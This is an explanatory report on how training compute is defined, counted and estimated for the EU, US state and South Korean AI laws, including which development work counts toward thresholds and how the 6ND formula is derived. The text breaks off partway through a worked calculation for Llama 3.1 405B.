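# Estimating training compute for AI regulation, and how far it can be understated

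## Training compute and the laws that depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union, South Korea and three US states use this number to decide which models and developers are subject to special safety duties. The duties differ from place to place, but mostly involve assessing a model's dangers, publishing how the developer manages them, and reporting serious incidents.

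No instrument can measure training compute from a finished model, so the developer calculates it from the model's design or from data centre records, and in the EU reports the result to the regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders about this reliance on developers. The signatories complained that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including the compute figures.

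### The basic terms

A language model is in effect a very large formula. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and the computer combines these numbers with the model's parameters, the values that training sets. It does this almost entirely by multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part). A FLOP count measures the amount of work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many texts write FLOPS for both, so readers should check which is meant.

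Training proceeds in small steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of training text through the model to get predictions, typically of the next token at each position. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors in those predictions to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts the parameters (a parameter update) and takes the next batch. A finished model needs only forward passes to answer a user's question. Developers also run forward passes without backward passes during development, for example when they have one model write training text for another. EU law treats these forward passes differently depending on which threshold is being applied.

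For a dense model, meaning one that sends every token through all of its parameters, a forward and a backward pass together take about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the EU's executive reads its own AI law, give the rule as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (Many papers write N for P, hence the name 6ND.) Take a developer with 17 trillion tokens of training text. A model with 1 billion parameters would need 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 operations. With 100 billion parameters the figure is about 10^25, and with a trillion parameters about 10^26. These happen to be the three numbers that the laws use.

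### Why legislators count operations

Legislators would rather regulate models by what they can do, but capability is hard to define in law. The European Commission concluded that it could not precisely list the abilities that make a model "general-purpose". It chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable.

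A developer can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test. It has to reserve chips for a large training run months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will perform. A duty tied to compute can therefore begin before the model reaches the public, and in some cases before training ends.

The number of operations also tracks the cost of training. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes in its worked examples that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. If a chip-hour costs $2 (an assumed round price), 10^25 operations cost about $11 million and 10^26 cost about $112 million. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most small firms without lawmakers having to define a small firm.

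Training compute is a weak basis for regulation because it measures what went into a model and only indirectly indicates what the model can do. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. California's legislature similarly conceded, in the findings of its act, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

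### The thresholds

The EU has two compute thresholds with different legal weight. The higher one is in Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The lower one, 10^23, appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission based the lower threshold on eight commercial models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

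Both European thresholds have exceptions. A model above 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose only if it can also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and it does not count if it can do only a narrow task. For example, the European Commission says that a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose. The developer of a model above 10^25 may argue that it does not match the most advanced models, but the developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds.

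The American state laws set a higher and firmer threshold. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It covers foundation models (broadly trained models that suit many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations, which work on whole numbers, do not appear in the European wording. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training of" such a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, so a developer cannot wait for the final count before checking whether it is covered.

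The act also sorts frontier developers by revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that most of the obligations fall on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, together with that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that raises enough capital for a 10^26 run but has little revenue therefore has some duties under the act but avoids most of them.

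New York and Illinois have largely copied this scheme. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, relied on a cost test, with $100 million of spending on compute as the main threshold, but the amended act follows California. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as the first such requirement in US law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three states'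 laws apply to developers based elsewhere once people in the state can use their models.

The 10^26 figure mirrors the reporting threshold in the federal Executive Order 14110 of 2023, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute.

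| Law | Operations | Who must count | Revenue or cost condition | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, plus language, image or video output (indicative only) | Provider that places the model on the EU market | None | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content; open-source releases escape some of these |
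| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, cumulative | The same provider | None | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | For all: transparency reports and incident reports. For large developers: also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
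| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers, on California's pattern | $500 million, on California's pattern | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers, on California's pattern | Main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
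| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26, cumulative | AI business operators | None for this duty | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, and a system for handling safety incidents |

The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under the three American acts, which set their threshold at 10^26. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above that threshold so far and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

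### The EU's two meanings of training compute

The two European thresholds also count different things. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission takes "training compute" to mean the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates, which are the forward and backward passes of training. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it uses a cumulative total. This total also includes other work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as generating private synthetic data (training text that a model has written). Even the cumulative total excludes several kinds of work, and defining the exact boundary needs some care.

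Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on updating its model and another 3 × 10^24 on having an existing model write training text that it does not publish. Under the narrow meaning, the total is 8 × 10^24, which is below 10^25. Under the cumulative meaning, it is 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The developer cannot choose the narrow meaning by arguing that its model has no systemic risk, because the cumulative count determines whether it does. In practice, a developer that could reach 10^25 has to track the cumulative total from the start, while one near 10^23 needs to track only the narrow total.

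The definitions are in paragraphs 118 and 119 of the guidelines. Cross-references elsewhere in the document give 115 and 116, which are now the wrong paragraphs.

### When one firm modifies another firm's model

Many firms train an existing model further for their own purposes. If the original developer does this, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute used in the further training to the model's existing total. It counts the model as beginning with pre-training, the first and biggest stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. If an unconnected firm does the further training, the question is whether that firm has become the provider of a new model.

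Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification takes more than one third as much training compute as the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25.

The bar moves with the original because the same additional text costs more operations on a larger model. For a dense model that the modifier trains in full, the parameter count appears on both sides and drops out:

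6 × P × D(new) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original), so D(new) > ⅓ × D(original)

The rule then depends on whether the modifier has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level now and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

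If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. This threshold can be much stricter than one based on the actual figure, so a modifier close to it has good reason to attempt an estimate. It is six times stricter for an original model of 6 × 10^25 operations, and sixty times stricter for an ordinary general-purpose model of 6 × 10^24.

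A firm that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting it and summarizing the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the heavier obligations.

The one-third ratio leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and a second, independent firm adds 2 × 10^24. The addition is 22% of the original, so the second firm is not a provider on the indicative test, and the first firm is not responsible for work that someone else did. Yet training the resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total. The Commission could still act, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic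 risk, and the one-third ratio is only an indication of that. But neither firm has to make a count that would bring the model to the Commission's notice.

### The review of the 10^25 line

The EU's higher threshold appears to be unchanged as of December 2026, despite more than a year of discussion. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change it without a new law, by adopting a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), so that the threshold keeps up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year but, according to the National Law Review, may only recommend changes.

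Pressure to revise the threshold came early. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, and that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025. An internal Commission note then listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed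 other parts of the law but did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

It is less clear than the lobbying suggests whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. One reason to raise it is that cheaper and faster chips bring more and more models over 10^25 operations, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model that took 10^25 a few years ago may now take a fraction of that. The case for raising it is stronger if the aim is to catch only the leading models of the day, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, while the case for lowering it is stronger if the aim is to catch every model above some fixed level of danger.

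## Deciding which work belongs in the total

A developer has to decide what to count before it can calculate training compute. The run that produces the released model is only part of the computation behind it. Developers also test ideas in small experiments, abandon attempts that go wrong, use other models to write training text, train helper models to score the main model's answers, and evaluate the result. Whether a model near a threshold exceeds it can depend on which of these activities are counted.

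### The Commission's list

The most detailed official list of which work to count is in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines. The list matters mainly for the cumulative total that is compared with the 10^25 threshold, since only parameter updates count towards the 10^23 threshold.

The list builds on recital 111 of the AI Act (recitals are explanatory passages that precede a law's articles), which names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples of work to count. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods are too varied and change too fast. It asks providers to follow a general rule instead, which is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then names work that belongs in the total:

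- All computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, in pre-training, fine-tuning or any other stage.
- The forward passes that generate synthetic training data, if the data is not publicly accessible. Samples that the developer throws away count too. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the cost of all 100 goes into the total.
- The training of any existing weights (another word for parameters) that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point for the new model.

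The Commission also gives examples of work that a provider may leave out:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may look no different from other public data.
- Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).
- Work that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it. The examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards.
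- Training a parent model, meaning one whose outputs the developer uses to train the new model (a method called distillation).
- Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the scores.
- Recomputing activations, which are the intermediate results of a forward pass. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard these results and calculate them again during the backward pass.

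A provider "need not" count the excluded work but may. The Commission warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

Whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts depends largely on whether the developer keeps any of the data. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^24 operations having a model write mathematics problems. If it trains on a tenth of the problems, all the operations count, because the Commission regards the discarded problems as necessary for finding the good ones. If the whole batch turns out to be useless and the developer deletes it, the work is a failed experiment and none of the operations count. On a strict reading, all of them would count if the developer kept even one problem in a thousand.

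The exemption for public data also looks easy to exploit. The Commission sets no condition on who published the data or when, so a developer could apparently generate a dataset in private, publish it shortly before training and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

### Other standards

The American state laws are much less specific. California's definition, which the other two states closely follow, covers the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data, parent models, evaluations or failed runs. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations updating a model's parameters and 3 × 10^25 generating private training text, its total under the EU rule is 1.1 × 10^26. In California the total could be 8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, depending on whether "training" a model includes producing the data for it. Only the higher figure exceeds the state's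 threshold.

The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out recomputed activations and "discarded versions or branches" of a model. It does not discuss synthetic data, distillation or evaluations.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would by default count all the resources that go into developing a system, including those used for data curation, parent models and discarded branches, because they expect developers to exploit any narrower rule. They allow two main exemptions, one for resources that were already openly available and one for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Unlike the Commission's exemption for open resources,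 theirs has a safeguard under which regulators could still count a resource that the developer itself released shortly beforehand, for example within six months of starting work on the new model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fourth approach. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. Under this approach, computation from a doubtful technique counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

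Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each practice move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it afterwards. The positions matched the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program, so all of that play belongs in the total. But a bank of mathematics problems can help train any number of models, so they would leave out the work of writing it.

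| Work | European Commission, cumulative total | US state laws | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count | Count, except training that only reduces risk | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Silent | Silent | Count | Leave out if reusable; count if tied to the model's current state |
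| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Silent | Silent | Leave out if already open and free | Leave out |
| Merged or inherited weights | Count | Later modification counts; silent on merging | Count all parts if the developer trains them further together | Count, unless already open and free | Merged: count each part's own training. Reused as a starting point: count only the largest |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Silent | Silent | Count, except tests that only reduce risk | Not named; the two questions leave it out |
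| Exploratory research, failed runs, discarded branches | Leave out if only people learn from it | Silent | Leave out discarded branches; silent on research | Count, with a grey area for basic research | Leave out |
| Training of parent and auxiliary models | Leave out | Silent | Silent | Count | Leave out if the helper is fixed; count if both models train together |
| Recomputed activations | Leave out | Silent | Leave out | Count | No specific rule |

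These standards differ most clearly on private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues want to treat a developer that generates data in-house like one that buys it, and they doubt that an auditor could tell whether a model generated a dataset, or which one did. Both points have some merit, but recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, as they acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have adopted their rule without disregarding the recital.

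The Commission seems to have changed its mind about parent models. Casper and colleagues cited the draft guidelines in support of counting the "teacher" models used in distillation. The final text leaves out the training of those models, which is the exclusion Casper and colleagues were most concerned to prevent.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that recomputation only replaces stored information and does not make the model more capable. Two developers could train identical models, but only the one whose chips had little memory would need to recompute. Casper and colleagues would still count the repeated work because the hardware performs it, and they would count multiplications by zero for the same reason. Counting all of these operations makes the total harder to manipulate but a slightly worse guide to the model's abilities.

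The standards also differ on what counts as a single model. The Forum would treat a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two models with two totals, even if they always run together. Erben and colleagues would not combine the compute of several models that take turns answering questions. Casper and colleagues count everything upstream of the "system", so a product built from several models would have one larger total.

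Finally, two of the proposals relax the rules for small items. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would exempt operations from detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The 20% allowance is generous for a developer near a threshold. With 9.5 × 10^24 tracked operations and 1.9 × 10^24 untracked ones, the untracked share is only 17%, but including it raises the total to 1.14 × 10^25, above a threshold of 10^25.

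### How much compute goes into experiments

Exploratory and failed runs are the largest item the Commission leaves out. Developers rarely publish figures for them, but the available evidence suggests that most research compute is not used for the final runs of released models.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its computing budget in 2024. Press reports, based on documents that investors had received, gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for answering users' queries, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

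Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. Epoch estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of the $5 billion R&D total. That total is also uncertain, because the source documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter of the year. Still, even at its highest estimated cost, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

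Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with the training compute of the companies' released models. They converted operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

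where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. For most models they used a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from such ranges. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each spending period with the models that came out one quarter later.

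The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees for outside computing services but not the hardware it owns, so the true share of its final runs may be lower. The main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix gives 1 to 10%, and the lower range would make that stage more expensive.

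The best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models together with their training data and methods. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports how much electricity the institute used on its earlier OLMo models. Final training used 913 megawatt-hours, and 813 development runs used another 459. Development used about half as much electricity as final training, or about a third of the combined total.

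Development took a much larger share of compute in the next generation, Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the model, of which 6.85 million, or 82%, went to development. Development here includes failed runs, searches for good training settings, and ablations (runs that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect). It excludes synthetic data, for which the institute used another 4.9 million chip-hours on a different type of chip. The paper gives the earlier generation's development share as about 50% of the total, but 50% was the ratio of development to training. Measured in energy, development's share of the total rose from about 33% to 81%.

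| Developer | Total for development and final runs | Share in final runs | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Spending |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Spending |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Spending |
| Allen Institute, earlier OLMo models | 1,372 megawatt-hours | 67% | Electricity |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 18% | Chip time |

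Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages. A developer that only pre-trains a model has one set of choices to test, while the Olmo 3 process had at least six. Experiments took 68.5% of the chip time in pre-training, 97.5% in the middle stage (training on specially selected data), and between 91 and 93% in reinforcement learning. A final fine-tuning run often takes little compute, but the institute tried many versions before choosing one.

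None of these shares is a share of operations, which is what the laws count. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of idle time, debugging and failed jobs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations. If final runs take 10% of spending and achieve twice the utilisation of everything else, their share of the operations is

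(0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%

Morrison and colleagues conclude the opposite in the 2026 paper, writing that lower utilisation would make the gap larger when measured in operations. That appears to be a mistake, because lower utilisation in experiments reduces the experiments' share of total operations.

The spending figures also include work that the Commission does count. OpenAI's other 90% includes synthetic data generation along with experiments and basic research, and no public source gives separate figures for them. So the figures give only an upper limit on what a developer could exclude as exploratory.

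### Whether experiments should count

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum give much the same reason for leaving experiments out. An experiment shows researchers which method works, but its operations do not shape the final parameters. Erben and colleagues add that such lessons contribute to the field's general progress. Every new model benefits from years of other people's earlier work, and nobody proposes to include that work in the total.

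This argument is strongest when two developers arrive at the same model. Suppose each trains it with 8 × 10^24 operations, but one succeeds at the first attempt and the other only after two failed runs of the same size. If failed runs count, the second developer's total is 2.4 × 10^25, and the EU presumes that its model carries systemic risk, although the two models are identical. The total would then partly measure how inefficient the developer was.

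Work shared between models is also difficult to assign. The Olmo 3 project produced two sizes of model, each in an ordinary and a reasoning version, and the experiments served all four. The final training of the larger reasoning model took about 1.2 million chip-hours. Assigning all 6.85 million hours of development to that model multiplies its total by 6.6, while splitting them equally among the four models multiplies it by 2.4. Neither division is obviously right, and a developer near a threshold would choose the one that gave the lower total.

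It also matters whether developers can predict the total, because the AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations. A developer can forecast the compute for the main run from its plan, but cannot easily forecast how many attempts the later stages will need. In Olmo 3, those stages consisted almost entirely of experiments.

The main argument for including experiments and discarded work is the amount of compute that otherwise goes uncounted. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out discarded branches and similar work allows developers to keep substantial parts of the development process from oversight, and the later spending figures support this. Experiments also clearly make models better. A developer might spend 5 × 10^25 operations finding an excellent mix of training data and then need only 9 × 10^24 for the final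 run. Its model could be more capable than a rival's trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on an ordinary mix, yet only the rival's model exceeds the EU threshold.

The choice of which work to count can change which of two models appears larger. In a later analysis, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. The evidence for the second claim is indirect: OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

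But adding experiments to the total would not reliably identify the more capable models either. Lessons spread through publications, rumours and people who change jobs, and a company that learns the excellent recipe this way can train an equally good model without the 5 × 10^25 operations of research. Copying has limits, and Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Even so, the compute used for experiments measures how hard a method was to discover, not how dangerous the resulting model is.

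Counting more than the final run would also lower the thresholds in practice. If final runs make up between 10 and 23% of all operations, a limit of 10^25 on the total would cover developers whose final runs used only 1 to 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Legislators could raise the limit to compensate, but no single adjustment would suit every developer, because the ratio of total to final compute varies too much. The Allen Institute's ratio rose from 1.5 to more than 5 between two generations of models.

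Exclusion is therefore the better rule for deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold, but developers could still disclose the excluded compute. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which a developer lists each activity, its compute and the reason for any exemption. A regulator could then at least question a large item labelled "exploratory". The Allen Institute has shown that a laboratory can measure its experiments stage by stage, although a company with many teams and unreleased projects would find this harder.

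Part of the Commission's exclusion, for experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans", may not last. Developers already use software that automatically tries many training settings and picks the best, and Morrison and colleagues expect language models that refine training recipes to further increase the resources experiments use. If a program runs the experiments, reads the results and sets up the final run, it is hard to say that a human has learnt anything. On a literal reading, those experiments would count, so a developer's total would rise if it automated its research.

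### Restarts, branches and reused weights

A developer does not always know whether a piece of work is an abandoned experiment or part of the model. During a long run, the developer regularly saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Suppose a run becomes unstable after 4 × 10^24 operations. The developer goes back to a checkpoint saved at 3 × 10^24, changes a setting and finishes the run with another 6.5 × 10^24. The released model is the product of 9.5 × 10^24 operations, but the chips performed 1.05 × 10^25.

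The Frontier Model Forum would presumably exclude the lost stretch as a discarded version, and Erben and colleagues would exclude it because they count only updates that end up in the deployed model. Casper and colleagues would include it. The Commission does not mention restarts. Its general rule favours leaving the stretch out, because none of those updates survive. But the Commission also wants developers to count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in a model they release, and the lost stretch consisted of such updates. California's reference to the "original training run" raises the same doubt at 10^26 for a run ten times larger. A developer this close to a threshold would be safer counting the lost stretch, or at least recording it and the reason for omitting it.

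The operations before the checkpoint clearly count toward the total under the Commission's rule. If a developer stops a run at 6 × 10^24 operations, calls it an experiment, and later begins a "new" run of 6 × 10^24 from the saved parameters, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, because the second run started from the weights the first produced.

Training that splits into branches is harder to count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes two copies, and trains each on a different mix of data with another 1.5 × 10^24. If it releases the better copy and deletes the other, the total is 9.5 × 10^24, as long as the deleted branch is treated as having only informed the researchers. If it averages the two copies instead, both branches contribute weights, and the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25. This puts the model over the 10^25 threshold, even though the averaging itself takes almost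 no computation. Erben and colleagues would reach the same figure by counting the shared training once and adding both branches. They report that merging parallel branches is already standard practice at some developers.

Excluding the deleted branch is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's treatment of synthetic data. When a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the other 90 count because they were necessary for the selection. If a developer trains ten versions of a model from different random starting points, with 2 × 10^24 operations each, and releases the best, the same reasoning gives a total of 2 × 10^25, while excluding discarded branches gives 2 × 10^24. The Commission gives no example of this kind. The rule is probably best read as counting candidates that are mass-produced for automatic selection, but not a few alternatives that researchers compare and learn from.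 A developer could reasonably dispute the boundary between the two.

Many developers train a series of small experimental models to predict how a large one will perform. The total excludes the compute for these models if the developer discards them and keeps only the lessons. If the developer instead uses a small model's parameters as the starting point for a larger one, the compute for both counts, so a small run of 2 × 10^24 operations followed by a large one of 8.5 × 10^24 gives a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The Commission applies this rule even when the starting weights are openly available, whereas Casper and colleagues would exempt such weights. When a firm builds on an unconnected firm's model, however, the one-third test for modifications applies first.

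The standards diverge most when a developer reuses several models at once. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its parameters). They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. If the developer then trains the combination with another 10^24 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 under their approach and 1.01 × 10^26 under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators return to adding up all the parts if that happens.

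## Estimating from the model's architecture

Once a developer has decided which work to count, it can estimate the compute for each item from the model's architecture. It calculates how many multiplications and additions the model requires per token, then multiplies that by the number of tokens. The calculation doesn't depend on the chips, so the developer can do it from a training plan before the run starts.

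For language models the calculation usually shrinks to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, still treats this as the standard approximation and uses it to compare open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. (For a mixture-of-experts model, N covers only the active parameters.)

### Where the six operations come from

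Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers by which the computer multiplies its inputs. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight for every token, or 2N operations per token for a model with N weights.

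The backward pass starts from the prediction error and moves towards the input. Suppose the computer has already calculated e, the rate at which the error changes as y changes. It then needs two further results for each weight:

- How the error depends on the weight itself. For w₁ this is e × x₁, which the computer adds to a total for all the tokens in the batch.
- How the error depends on the input, so that the layer before can do the same calculation. For x₁ this is e × w₁, which the computer adds to the matching products from every other unit that uses x₁.

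The backward pass computes two results for each weight, and each result takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight and the forward pass takes two, for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which the European Commission cites for its formula, also puts the backward pass at about twice the forward pass.

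The formula leaves out the parameter update because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. With a batch of 16 million tokens, each weight takes part in about 100 million operations between updates, so the few operations needed to adjust it are negligible. Kaplan and colleagues also leave out small steps such as rescaling the numbers between layers. Erben and colleagues agree that these are insignificant.

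### The count for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, for outsiders to repeat the calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. The formula yields

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.79 × 10^25

which is nearly four times the EU's higher threshold and well under half of the American one.

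The parameter count can be calculated from the model's dimensions. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, a length called the model's width, and passes the list through 126 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

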